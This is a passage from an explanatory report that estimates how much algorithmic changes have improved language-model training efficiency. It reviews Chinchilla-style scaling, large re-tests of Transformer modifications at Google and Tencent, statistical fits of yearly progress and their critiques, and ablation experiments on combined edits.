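Developers also need enough text to use the new numbers. Chinchilla needed 1.1 trillion more tokens than Gopher. DeepMind had them because its collection, judging by the published proportions, held more than 2 trillion tokens. A developer with only 300 billion tokens couldn't have followed the advice at Gopher's budget without repeating its text several times. Compute-equivalent gain attributes the whole improvement to the better split, but the improvement also depended on having more data, apart from the data's quality.

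### Training past the best ratio

The Chinchilla ratio minimizes the compute needed to train a model to a given loss, but running the model also takes compute. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens and then processing T tokens with it takes roughly 6ND + 2NT operations. The second term grows with model size but not with training length, so a developer who expects heavy use can reduce total compute by training a smaller model for longer.

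In the GPT-3 example, according to the formula, a model with 7.5 billion parameters trained on 2.8 trillion tokens can reach the same loss as one with 15 billion parameters trained on 1.2 trillion. The smaller model trains on about 380 tokens per parameter. Its training takes about 21% more compute, but it then needs half as much to process each token, so it uses less compute overall after processing about 1.5 trillion tokens.

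Developers now often train on far more data per parameter than the Chinchilla ratio. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a common, deliberate choice for models that will serve many requests, and gives the example of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter. Moonshot's Kimi K2 is harder to classify because it is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. It trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, or about 480 per active parameter but only about 15 per total parameter.

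Under the DeepMind formula, a model with 26 billion parameters could match the loss of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 with about half the training compute. This estimate is rough because Llama 3 was trained on different text from the runs used to fit the formula, and on about 30 times as many tokens as the longest of them. Measured by training compute alone, Meta's choice of the smaller model would count as a step backwards, with a compute-equivalent gain of about 0.5. But the smaller model needs less than a third as much arithmetic as the 26-billion-parameter one to process each token.

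## Re-tests of many proposed changes in one shared setup

Nearly all the gains described so far come from teams that tested their own ideas against their own baselines. A stricter test is to add many changes to one training program, one at a time, and keep everything else the same. In two large comparisons of this kind, from 2021 and 2026, most changes to the Transformer's design brought no clear improvement.

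### More than 40 changes at Google

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues at Google tested more than 40 changes to a T5 model with 223 million parameters. The model has an encoder that reads a text and a decoder that writes the answer. They trained each version to restore missing stretches of web text over about 34 billion tokens, then fine-tuned it on SuperGLUE, summarizing news articles and answering factual questions from memory. They also trained each version from scratch to translate English into German.

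The team used the same hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate) for every version, except that a few used a different optimizer. Most versions had about as many parameters as the baseline or needed about as many operations. To measure chance variation, the team trained each version five times for an eighth of the full length. The baseline's loss had a standard deviation of 0.005 across its five runs. The team ran the full training only once per version.

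Some changes came in several forms, so the main results cover 51 versions. Fifteen finished with a lower loss than the baseline, two of them by less than 0.01. These are some of the results:

| Version | Final loss | Parameters | Training steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.838 | 223 million | 3.50 |
| SwiGLU | 1.789 | 223 million | 3.53 |
| RMSNorm | 1.821 | 223 million | 3.68 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 1.821 | 232 million | 2.24 |
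| Best version of Synthesizer | 1.828 | 243 million | 3.01 |
| Switch Transformer | 1.758 | 1,100 million | 3.18 |
| Evolved Transformer | 1.863 | 217 million | 3.09 |
| Universal Transformer | 2.053 | 84 million | 0.88 |

Six of the fifteen, RMSNorm and five kinds of gated feed-forward layer, were short edits that added no parameters and didn't slow training. Most of the others had more parameters or ran more slowly. The Switch Transformer, a mixture of experts, had five times as many parameters as the baseline. The mixture of softmaxes, which averages several predictions of the next token, completed 36% fewer steps per second. Two of the fifteen were versions of Synthesizer, which Google researchers had developed in the codebase the team used for its tests.

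The comparison shared people as well as code with some of the work it tested. Shazeer, who proposed SwiGLU, co-wrote the comparison, as did developers of the Switch Transformer and Synthesizer. The success of these changes is therefore weaker evidence that they work for other researchers.

The number of apparent improvements also depends on the measure. On SuperGLUE, 28 of the 51 versions beat the baseline's score of 71.66. But what appears to be the same baseline design scored 74.14 in a side experiment, and only 18 versions beat that score. Evidently, whether ten of the changes look useful can depend on chance variation in a single fine-tuned score.

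Mistakes in the code could also have made good ideas fail. Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the implementations. Six replied, and all confirmed the code was correct.

### Tuning the Universal Transformer

To find out whether the fixed settings had worsened the results of some changes, the team tried to get better results from the Universal Transformer, which applies the same block repeatedly. Its inventors had reported that it outperformed the ordinary Transformer, but after 65,536 steps with the standard settings, its loss was 2.40, compared with 2.182 for the baseline.

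The team tried 25 more configurations. Only two improved on 2.40, by cutting the number of repetitions from 16 to 2 and slightly enlarging the model. The better of the two reached 2.265, which was still worse than the baseline.

Narang and colleagues use this to illustrate how hard such models are to tune. But the best configuration closed about 60% of the gap, an improvement of 0.135, which was more than twice SwiGLU's gain over the same number of steps. Poor settings can therefore hide a gain as large as that of the best short edit.

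### Accepted changes disappear into the baseline

The Google team's baseline already differed from the 2017 Transformer. It used pre-norm, which all current implementations had adopted by then, and T5's relative positions instead of the original sines and cosines. In the side experiment, the loss was 1.906 with the original positions and 1.840 with the relative ones. That drop of 0.066 is larger than SwiGLU's 0.049, but it isn't among the gains in the main comparison because the baseline already had relative positions.

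Zhao and colleagues, who ran the 2026 comparison at the Chinese company Tencent, built even more into their baseline: pre-norm, RMSNorm, rotary positions and SwiGLU. GEGLU, a close variant of SwiGLU, lowered the loss by 0.046 compared with a plain ReLU layer at Google, but it made no measurable difference at Tencent because the baseline already had a nearly identical gate.

Both comparisons therefore measure what a new proposal adds to a design that already includes earlier successful changes, so they provide little evidence of how much those earlier changes helped.

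### Nineteen changes at Tencent

Zhao and colleagues tested 19 modifications, though they report 20 because they count the unmodified baseline. They trained each 1.2-billion-parameter model on about 23 billion tokens, using AdamW with a maximum learning rate of 0.0003 and no tuning for individual changes. The main measure was average accuracy on 12 tests of knowledge, reading and common sense.

The team first trained the baseline with three random seeds. The scores were 48.20%, 48.15% and 48.53%, with a mean of 48.29% and a standard deviation of 0.21 points. This spread is the noise floor, because a smaller difference could easily come from chance. The team then divided each change's lead over the baseline mean by the standard deviation:

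z = (score − 48.29) / 0.21.

If chance results follow a bell curve, a change with no effect has about a 5% probability of landing more than two standard deviations from the mean. With 19 independent tests of useless changes, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 0.62.

The tests aren't fully independent because they share the same baseline runs, but the risk is similar. Zhao and colleagues therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. This lowered the threshold for each change to 0.26%, equivalent to a difference of about three standard deviations. Before the correction, six changes were better than the baseline, six were worse and seven fell within the noise. After it, two were better and five were worse.

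They also trained 12 of the changes, and one baseline, at three billion parameters. The table gives the difference from the baseline in points:

| Change | 1.2 billion parameters | In standard deviations | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick, a replacement for softmax | +0.93 | 4.47 | +0.95 |
| HybridNorm, with post-norm on the feed-forward layers | +0.67 | 3.19 | diverged |
| Query-key normalization | +0.53 | 2.51 | +1.39 |
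| Sandwich normalization | +0.51 | 2.45 | +0.99 |
| Squared ReLU | +0.49 | 2.36 | +0.93 |
| Selective attention, in which some heads block tokens for others | +0.45 | 2.15 | +1.07 |
| Query-key normalization with GEGLU | +0.34 | 1.60 | +1.69 |
| Selective attention with query-key normalization | +0.23 | 1.11 | +1.18 |
| Simplified Hyper-Connections | −2.03 | −9.79 | diverged |
| Attention Residuals | −6.11 | −29.47 | −6.67 |
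| SSMax, which rescales attention scores | −6.21 | −29.94 | diverged |
| Sigmoid attention | −16.12 | −77.68 | −18.03 |

HybridNorm also survived the correction but diverged at the larger size, which leaves Softpick as the only change to pass both tests.

The results at three billion parameters are more favourable to short edits than this count suggests. All seven candidates that finished training still beat the baseline, although their order changed, with Softpick falling from first to sixth. The top three all included query-key normalization, which had missed the corrected threshold in the smaller model.

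The team compared all seven edits with a single baseline run, so the results aren't independent, and an unlucky baseline run would have raised every lead. But the smallest lead, 0.93 points, is more than four times the standard deviation at 1.2 billion parameters, so luck alone is unlikely to explain it. The largest lead is suspiciously high, because it exceeds the 1.60 points that the baseline gained from being two and a half times as large. Most likely, several of these edits do help, but a weak baseline run exaggerated how much.

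### How firm is the result for Softpick?

The evidence for Softpick is weaker than its z-score suggests. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, but the bell-curve calculation assumes that estimate is exact. With a test that allows for this uncertainty, Softpick's first run has a p-value of about 0.06, meaning a 6% probability of a difference at least this large if the change had no effect. That would be too high to meet even the uncorrected threshold.

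Zhao and colleagues also trained Softpick with three seeds and compared these runs with the three baseline runs. This stronger test gave a p-value of 0.0053. They argue that it needs no correction for multiple comparisons because it concerns a single method. But they chose Softpick for extra runs because it was the strongest change of its type, so the number of candidates still matters. Multiplying 0.0053 by 19 gives 0.10, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold.

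It's also unclear whether the seeds changed the order of the text. One part of the paper describes each seed as changing both the initial weights and the order, but another describes the order as fixed. If it was fixed, the noise floor leaves out one source of chance variation.

A more basic problem is that the team tested a different formula from the published one. Ordinary attention uses the softmax function to turn scores into positive weights that sum to one. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, wanted to let a head ignore every token, so they defined the weight of token i as

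max(0, e^(xᵢ) − 1) / Σⱼ |e^(xⱼ) − 1|,

where x is the list of scores. Zhao and colleagues instead subtracted 1/n from each softmax weight, where n is the number of tokens, and set negative results to zero. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, the published formula gives weights of 0.79, 0.21 and 0. The Tencent version gives 0.33, 0 and 0, so the second token drops out completely.

The published version of Softpick did poorly in larger models. Zuhri and colleagues found that its training loss was 0.004 higher than softmax's at 340 million parameters, but 0.12 higher at 1.8 billion. The larger model was also less accurate than its softmax counterpart on all four tests, by nearly six points on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. One possible cause is that 21% of its attention heads produced almost no output by the end of training, versus 9% in the smaller model. The Tencent result therefore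 supports a variant of Softpick but doesn't replicate the original.

### Rankings that change with size

HybridNorm and Softpick both did well at one size and badly at another. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, studied this problem with ten architectures, training more than 100 models with about 15 million to 40 billion parameters. They used the same codebase as the 2021 comparison. Three of the architectures had these SuperGLUE scores:

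| Parameters in the ordinary Transformer | Ordinary Transformer | Evolved Transformer | Transformer with GELU gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 56.9 | 57.1 | 57.0 |
| 60 million | 65.3 | 66.2 | 67.4 |
| 223 million | 74.0 | 70.5 | 74.5 |
| 738 million | 78.3 | 77.1 | 74.3 |
| 2.9 billion | 81.5 | 78.3 | 82.9 |

The Evolved Transformer, which came from an automated search, was slightly ahead of the ordinary Transformer at the two smallest sizes and behind it at the other three. Its loss was also 0.02 lower at the smallest size and 0.06 higher at the largest. A laboratory that tested only small models could have chosen the design that did worse at larger sizes.

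The gated model fell behind once and then recovered. That may be chance, because the scores come from single runs and the baseline in the 2021 comparison varied by about 2.5 points on the same benchmark. The gated model's loss was 0.12 lower than its rival's at the smallest size, but this lead disappeared at the largest. Model size explains some of that change, because the smallest gated model had 26 million parameters compared with its rival's 16 million, while the largest had slightly fewer than its rival.

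Tay and colleagues also fitted a line to each architecture's performance as compute increased. For pretraining loss, the ordinary Transformer had the steepest slope, at 0.54, compared with 0.49 for the gated version and 0.25 for Performer, which replaces attention with an approximation that needs less compute. They conclude that drastic changes to attention are risky in an expensive run, but that small departures from the Transformer tend to keep its scaling behaviour, which is fairly reassuring for short edits.

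### When loss and accuracy disagree

Models with the same loss can differ greatly on practical tasks. Tay and colleagues trained a version of MLP-Mixer, which replaces attention in the encoder with a learned mixing of positions. It had 2.86 billion parameters and a loss of 1.61, the same loss as an ordinary Transformer with 738 million parameters. After fine-tuning, the Mixer scored 57.3 on GLUE, a set of language tasks, but the Transformer scored 86.4.

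Zhao and colleagues found similar mismatches among changes to the attention layer:

| Model | Validation loss | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Query-key normalization | 2.477 | 48.8% |
| Baseline | 2.489 | 48.3% |
| Sigmoid attention | 2.547 | 32.2% |
| SSMax | 2.563 | 42.1% |
| Attention Residuals | 2.817 | 42.2% |

Sigmoid attention computes each token's weight independently instead of making the weights sum to one. Its loss was 2–3% above the baseline's, but its accuracy fell by 16 points. SSMax and Attention Residuals ended with almost the same accuracy despite very different losses.

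A ranking by loss would have put sigmoid attention and SSMax clearly below the baseline, though it would have understated how badly they failed. They raised the loss by about five and six times as much as query-key normalization lowered it. Zhao and colleagues therefore go too far in arguing that such a ranking would have missed these failures.

The figures for that damage are also inconsistent. The team reports that sigmoid attention's accuracy on LAMBADA fell from 42% to nearly zero and that scores on the other 11 tests fell by 3 to 8 points each, which averages to a drop of at most 11 points, not 16.

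Loss doesn't reliably show small gains either. When the team retrained the baseline on different hardware, average accuracy differed by only 0.01 points, but loss differed by 0.015, which is more than the 0.012 reduction from query-key normalization.

### Why did so many changes fail?

Narang and colleagues considered five explanations: an unusual codebase, unsuitable tasks, a lack of tuning, mistakes in the code, and changes that don't work outside the setup where their inventors tested them. They favoured the last explanation. They argued that a useful change should work without special tuning, and that a few more of the changes would have worked by chance if a lack of tuning were the main problem.

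This is a fair standard for a developer who wants an edit that works immediately. But shared settings usually come from earlier work on the baseline, so they favour it. They can also hide the main benefit of a change, such as pre-norm's tolerance of higher learning rates.

LayerScale may have failed at Tencent for a related reason. It multiplies each layer's output by learned factors, which started at 0.0001, a value taken from work on image models. It scored 0.91 points below the baseline, perhaps only because its layers learned too slowly. Zhao and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't try other starting values.

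Some of the methods that failed in the Tencent tests were simplified or altered versions of the originals. The tested version of Hyper-Connections keeps the ordinary residual path and adds a slow running average of layer outputs. It leaves out the learned mixing of several copies of the residual stream, which produced most of the gain in the original experiments. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about the published method.

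For Attention Residuals, Zhao and colleagues say they checked their code line by line against the original paper. But their formula divides each score by √d, where d is the width of the token's vector. *Delta Attention Residuals* and *Dual Attention Residuals* (2026) both give the original formula without that division. With a width of 2,048, the learned query has to become about 45 times as large to be equally selective. Zhao and colleagues also started the queries at small random values instead of zero. These differences may have slowed learning, though it's unclear whether they explain a loss 0.33 above the baseline's.

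Their sigmoid attention divides every weight by the length of the passage, which was 1,024 tokens. Even a head that focuses on one token therefore passes on at most about a thousandth of that token's value, unless the learned matrices grow to compensate. This may be one reason the model did so badly at retrieving a particular word.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that Hyper-Connections and Attention Residuals may help only in much larger models. The gains from Attention Residuals are consistent with this, since they come from large mixtures of experts. However, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* describes another difference in the code, a learned scale in the normalization step, which its developers kept because it improved their results. Size does not explain Hyper-Connections well, because Zhu and colleagues reported gains in ordinary models with one and seven billion parameters.

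Zhao and colleagues chose changes that covered several parts of the Transformer, and required each to have a published test on a model with at least 500 million parameters. They don't claim the list is complete or random, so two successes in 19 isn't a success rate for research in general. Unpublished ideas would probably succeed less often, since published ones had already looked good to their inventors. A list that included pre-norm or rotary positions would probably have a higher success rate.

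### Gains too small to detect

A change that fails a significance test may still save compute. In the Tencent runs, moving from 1.2 to 3 billion parameters on the same amount of text took about 2.5 times the compute and raised the baseline's score by 1.60 points. The corrected threshold is about 0.63 points. At the same rate of improvement, reaching it takes a compute-equivalent gain of

2.5^(0.63/1.60) ≈ 1.4.

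The true figure may be somewhat lower if the larger baseline run was weak. Even so, a single run in this setup could easily fail to show the gain from Canon layers (about 1.4) or Muon (1.1 to 1.4 against well-tuned AdamW).

Small gains can also combine into a large one. Five edits that each cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.15 would together halve it, if their effects multiplied. But probably none would pass if each were tested alone with a single run.

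## Statistical estimates from published models

Another approach ignores individual changes and estimates their combined compute-equivalent gain from models that researchers have already published.

### A scaling law with a time term

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected results for more than 400 models published between 2012 and 2023. The results are perplexities on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, an older text collection. For 231 of the models, the team also had the publication date, the number of parameters N and the size of the training text D. To these it fitted the formula

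L = (A/N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀)),

where Y is the publication date and Y₀ a reference year. Without the exponential factors, this is the DeepMind formula with the irreducible loss left out. The factors lower the predicted loss a little every year, even if N and D stay the same, so a later model performs as if it had more parameters and more text than it really has. This "effective" number of parameters grows at a rate of a/α a year, and effective data at b/β.

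The fitted values were α = 0.068, a = 0.004, β = 0.040 and b = 0.036. Effective parameters therefore grew by a factor of e^(0.004/0.068), or 1.06, each year, and effective data by e^(0.036/0.040), or 2.46. Together, these multiplied effective compute by 2.6 each year. When the team refitted the formula to random resamples of the data, the median time for the required compute to halve was 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. In a later version of the paper, Ho and colleagues kept the estimate of about 8 months but gave a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months.

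The fit attributes nearly all the progress to better use of data, but this split is unreliable. The intervals for a and b both include zero, and a higher estimate of one comes with a lower estimate of the other, so only the combined rate is reasonably stable.

### From a yearly rate to 22,000

Extrapolating the rate of algorithmic progress from 2014 to 2023, Ho and colleagues estimate that this progress had the same effect as using about 22,000 times more compute. Actual training compute grew about a millionfold over the same period. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms therefore account for about 42% of the combined growth and compute for 58%.

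Small errors in the rate compound into very large errors in the total over ten years. The total would be about 340 at one end of the first interval and about 100 million at the other. The team also cautions that it never observed a gain of 22,000, or even 10,000, between any two models in its data.

It used Shapley values to divide up the improvement in perplexity itself. This method switches each factor from its old value to its new one, in every possible order, and averages the improvement that each switch brings. Some of the results are:

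| Models compared | More parameters and data | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network of 2012 and LSTM of 2016 | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network of 2012 and GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| LSTM of 2016 and GPT-3 | 89% | 11% |
| Transformer of 2018 and GPT-2 | 95% | 5% |
| Transformer of 2018 and Gopher | 87% | 13% |

Algorithms account for a smaller share of progress in the later comparisons mainly because compute grew so fast after 2018. The team found no clear sign that algorithmic progress itself had slowed.

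To estimate the value of the Transformer, the team added a factor that lowers the loss of every Transformer by the same percentage. The best fit was 4.6%. In the fitted model, loss falls so slowly with compute that a 4.6% reduction is equivalent to using 7.2 times the compute, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7. That is about a fifth of the 22,000-fold total on a logarithmic scale. The estimated gain hardly changes with compute budget, from 6.6 times at 10²² FLOPs to 7.2 times at 10²⁵, because the team assumed the same percentage for models of every size. This result is therefore not evidence against the growing gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured.

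The team separately estimated the Chinchilla correction at 1.75-fold for a model of GPT-2's size and fourfold for PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters.

The 22,000-fold total overstates progress since 2017 because it starts three years before the Transformer. From mid-2017 to the end of 2023, halving every 8.4 months gives a factor of roughly 620. Dividing by 7.2 for the Transformer and 4 for the Chinchilla correction leaves about 22 for everything else, including better training text. This estimate assumes that the rate was constant and that the gains multiply, and each figure is very uncertain. Still, a factor of 22 leaves far less room for short code changes than the 22,000-fold total suggests.

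### What the fit can't separate

The formula has no term for pre-norm, SwiGLU or any other single edit. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that it can't reliably measure the effect of specific innovations and that experiments would do so better.

The estimate also counts gains from better training text as algorithmic progress. In one experiment the team cites, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality sources to a training set of fixed size cut a model's perplexity on Wikipedia articles from 8.27 to 5.59. The team estimates that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, so the change in text was equivalent to nearly four years of progress. This is an extreme case because the new text closely resembled the test articles, but it is evidence against Byrnes's claim, in discussing the paper, that better training data only slightly improves perplexity on a fixed set of texts.

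Changes in how researchers prepare and test models also complicate these estimates. Splitting words into fragments lowered one LSTM's perplexity by about 30% with no other change to the model. The team also calculates that the yearly reduction in loss from longer context windows may have been 10–60% as large as the reduction it attributes to algorithmic progress as a whole.

The hardest problem is separating the passage of time from the growth of compute. Economists face a similar difficulty with the Solow residual, the growth that labour and capital don't explain and that is attributed to technology. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that the usual model of AI progress is wrong because past algorithmic gains favoured large training runs. It offers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only while compute keeps growing. Under that alternative, a formula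 with a time term would still show steady progress, even though better algorithms would never improve results at an older compute budget.

Gundlach and colleagues note that the compute budgets of notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year. Steady growth of this kind produces the apparent progress in Byrnes's thought experiment about the LSTM. A commenter on Byrnes's post replied that the data include many models of different sizes from the same years after 2018. If later models with the same compute were no better, the fit should show no progress. This argument would hold for a collection of only Transformers. But the main formula gives LSTMs and Transformers the same exponents, so it can't directly represent the Transformer's steeper improvement with compute, and some of that improvement may be counted in the time term.

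The published results don't show which formula is right. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 variants, including some in which the exponents differed or changed over time. Those fitted the data nearly as well as the one they chose.

### Whitfill's selection-bias argument

The formula assumes that every laboratory has equally good algorithms at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows what can go wrong if some are ahead. He simplifies the problem by looking only at data:

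ln L = ln B − β ln D − b(Y − Y₀) − βε.

Here ε is a laboratory's lead over others in the same year, which the data used for the fit don't include. The rate of progress is b/β, so any error in β changes the estimate.

If laboratories with better algorithms can compete using a modest amount of text, while weaker rivals use much more to keep up, the models trained on more text will tend to have worse algorithms. The fit then underestimates the benefit of text, which makes β too low and the estimate of algorithmic progress too high. If the best laboratories also use the most text, the fit attributes some of the gains from better algorithms to the extra text and underestimates algorithmic progress. Whitfill finds both patterns plausible, since developers choose how much compute to use after they have seen how well their methods work in small experiments.

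He tested the effect by simulation, using the real dates and dataset sizes from the paper by Ho's team. With true progress set at 45% a year, the fit gave an estimate of 16.5% when ε and the amount of text were correlated at 0.5, and 93% when they were correlated at −0.5. The exact figures depend on his assumption about how much laboratories differ.

The size of the error in the real data is unknown, but Whitfill offers a first guess. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed give a β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues got about 0.04. If the experimental value is right, Ho and colleagues overestimated the rate of progress about ninefold, and the halving time would be more than six years instead of 8.4 months. Because progress compounds, the total gain would shrink by much more than a factor of nine, from 22,000-fold to about threefold.

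That correction is probably too large. The value of 0.37 describes loss above a floor, while Ho's team fitted a curve without one. A curve that levels off at a floor looks flatter when fitted without one, so the two exponents would differ even without selection bias. The team also tried adding a floor, but the estimate was about zero and the exponents barely changed, which suggests that the data were too noisy to locate it. Whitfill himself says the two studies could differ for many other reasons.

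### Newer estimates

Anson Ho, the paper's first author, called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in a 2026 review for Epoch AI. He also collected later estimates, with central values from about 3 to 20 times less compute a year and error bars from about 1.1 to 300 times.

He had co-written one of these himself. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced perplexity with 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty, and predicts a higher score the further C exceeds the difficulty. This puts all the models on one scale, even if they never took the same tests. The team then assumed that

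C = k ln F + b,

where F is training compute and b now stands for the quality of a model's algorithms and data. To find k, it compared models within the same Llama family, which share a training recipe but differ in size. This avoids much of the confusion between time and compute, because the recipe stays fixed while compute changes.

With an average k of 0.168, the team found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. But the answer depends heavily on the family:

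| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly reduction in compute (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5-fold (2 to 10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold (1 to 10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold (7 to 50) |

The result depends on only twelve models, four from each family. The central estimate rose from 6 to 9 when the team tracked the models with the highest b instead of the highest capability. The team also had to assume that k is the same for every recipe, which rules out gains that grow with scale.

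A simpler method is to pick a capability level and plot how the compute used to reach it fell over time. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, reports a median of 16-fold as well as the 60-fold rate in its title. Its overall guess for the next year was 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2- to 200-fold. Fitting a trend to only a few models can produce absurd results. In an example from Epoch AI's review, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, in a year.

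Anson Ho's best guess is that efficiency improves about tenfold a year, including training after the main run, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He says his estimate could change from day to day. He also finds it hard to believe that DeepSeek-V3 is about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, as this rate implies, because their designs aren't very different. He thinks better data and a few changes whose value grows with scale explain much of the gap. If so, a high yearly figure would be weak evidence for a steady supply of new code changes.

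### Amodei's compute multipliers

Company insiders can see improvements that never appear in public data. Amodei describes them as "compute multipliers", which measure savings in training cost, so a multiplier of 2 halves the cost of a given score. He says every leading company regularly finds multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes finds one of about 2, and occasionally one of about 10. In 2020, his team estimated the rate of improvement at 1.68-fold a year, excluding hardware and efficiency gains. In January 2025, he guessed that the rate had reached about fourfold. He gave no data for that guess, and because he measures savings in dollars, it can also include gains from better chips and better use of them.

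Byrnes objects that fourfold a year, continued for seven years, would be about 16,000-fold. Even on a cautious reading, he thinks Amodei's account implies at least 3,000-fold, far more than changes to the model can explain. He suspects double counting and gives two hypothetical examples:

- A company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed. It buys more chips, communication between them becomes harder, and the figure drops to 40%. Engineers then restore it to 60%. They might claim a multiplier of 1.5, but an outsider who counts the new chips as extra compute has already included that gain.
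- A new chip handles less precise numbers faster. Engineers adapt the training program to use them and cut costs by a factor of 1.3. An outsider would already count this as better hardware.

Byrnes can only guess at what Amodei counts. One commenter gave figures from large training runs, in a reply that an AI model mostly drafted. Google's PaLM used 46% of its chips' theoretical speed in 2022, Meta's Llama 3.1 used 38–43% in 2024, and Llama 4 used 39% in 2025. If these figures are right, engineers have mostly kept that share steady as clusters grew, which fits Byrnes's first example.

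Other commenters challenged Byrnes's reading of Amodei. One pointed out that Amodei's fourfold estimate was for the current rate, not for all seven years. Byrnes reworded his post but doubted that progress had sped up much, since easy improvements should have been more plentiful in 2020. The commenter answered that many more researchers now work on the problem. Another commenter had assumed that compute multipliers include better data, partly because developers use algorithms to filter it. Byrnes thought Amodei's wording made that unlikely.

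The commenter who supplied the utilization figures also objected that Byrnes had relied on tests of only a few innovations, and listed many others in DeepSeek's models and Kimi K2, including a more compact form of attention and the MuonClip optimizer. A member of Gundlach's team replied that the team's attempt to explain the gains experimentally, like the original estimate by Ho and colleagues, only covers progress up to 2023. Neither study can therefore test Amodei's figure for 2025.

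## Removing the changes together and measuring across scales

Statistical fits can't show what a single edit contributed, so Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments. They reverted the components of a small modern Transformer, first one at a time and then several at once, and repeated the main comparisons over a range of compute budgets. Four well-known short edits helped less together than their separate gains suggested. Most of the progress the team could explain came from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, and most of that gain appears only at large compute budgets.

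### One change at a time

The model for the single removals had 3.6 million parameters and trained on 20 tokens of web text per parameter, in passages of 128 tokens. The team tried several learning rates for each version of the model and recorded how much compute that version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version reached.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Post-norm to pre-norm, both with RMSNorm | 1.87 |
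| SGD to AdamW | 1.67 |
| Sinusoidal to rotary positions | 1.44 |
| GELU to SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Layer normalization to RMSNorm, both with pre-norm | 1.09 |
| One learning-rate schedule to another | less than 1.05 |
| Adam to AdamW | negligible |

The gain over SGD doesn't count as progress since 2017, because the first Transformer already used Adam. The value for rotary positions is somewhat higher than the 10–30% that EleutherAI measured in larger models. Gundlach and colleagues expect the rotary value to depend on passage length.

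A loss of 5.3 means a perplexity of about 200, which is equivalent to choosing among 200 equally likely tokens. These models probably have a width of 64. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the token vectors would then take up 3.2 million of the 3.6 million parameters, leaving about 0.4 million for the rest of the model. The team kept width at 16 times depth, so a width of 64 means four blocks. Pre-norm mainly helps deep stacks train, so a four-block model barely tests its benefit.

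### Four changes at once

The team then built what it calls a Retro Transformer by reverting four components together. It replaced SwiGLU with GELU, pre-norm RMSNorm with post-norm layer normalization, rotary positions with sinusoidal ones, and the cosine schedule with the inverse-square-root decay of 2017. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version should have been

1.17 × 1.44 × 1.87 × 1.09 × (a few per cent for the schedule) ≈ 3.55

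times as efficient. The measured gain was 1.33.

Gundlach and colleagues explain the shortfall with a car analogy. A modern car with a Model T engine might run worse than a Model T, because the old engine doesn't suit the new parts. Anyone who swapped in one old part at a time would overestimate what each new part contributed.

Suppose two edits halve the compute a model needs, but only when it has both. Removing either one loses the whole gain, so each appears to be worth 2×, and multiplying the two gives 4× when the true gain is 2×. Adding either one alone to the old recipe would underestimate the gain, since neither would seem to help. Edits that overlap, such as warm-up and pre-norm, each look much less valuable when removed from a recipe that has both than when added alone to an old one.

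Part of the gap between 3.55 and 1.33, however, arises because the gains were measured differently. The single gains come from training curves at one model size, while the 1.33 comes from lines fitted through the best results at many sizes. When the team used individual training curves for the joint gain as well, it was 2.7. Errors of about 7% in each of the four single gains would be enough to explain the remaining difference from 3.55, so the evidence that these gains fail to multiply is weaker than the gap between 3.55 and 1.33 suggests.

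The two methods probably disagree because a model of fixed size improves more slowly as training continues, which also inflated Primer's advantage over T5. With the fitted lines, the old recipe can use a larger model instead. For a developer who can choose the model's size, 1.33 is the better estimate at this scale.

### Adding changes to an older model

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) added changes to a small GPT-2 model rather than removing them. They trained each version for 50,000 steps and measured how soon it reached the baseline's final loss.

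| Added to the baseline | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary positions | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Product of the separate gains | 3.65 | 1.92 |

Here the gains almost multiply, which makes sense for edits that do unrelated jobs. But layer normalization was already part of the 2017 Transformer, so only the rotary positions have saved FLOPs since then. FlashAttention saves only machine time, so its 6% gain in the smaller model is almost certainly chance and gives a rough idea of the noise.

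The joint gain fell by about half when the model roughly doubled in size. Size alone may not explain the drop, because both models trained for the same number of steps. The larger one was therefore at an earlier stage of its training, when the benefit of a better recipe has had less time to grow.

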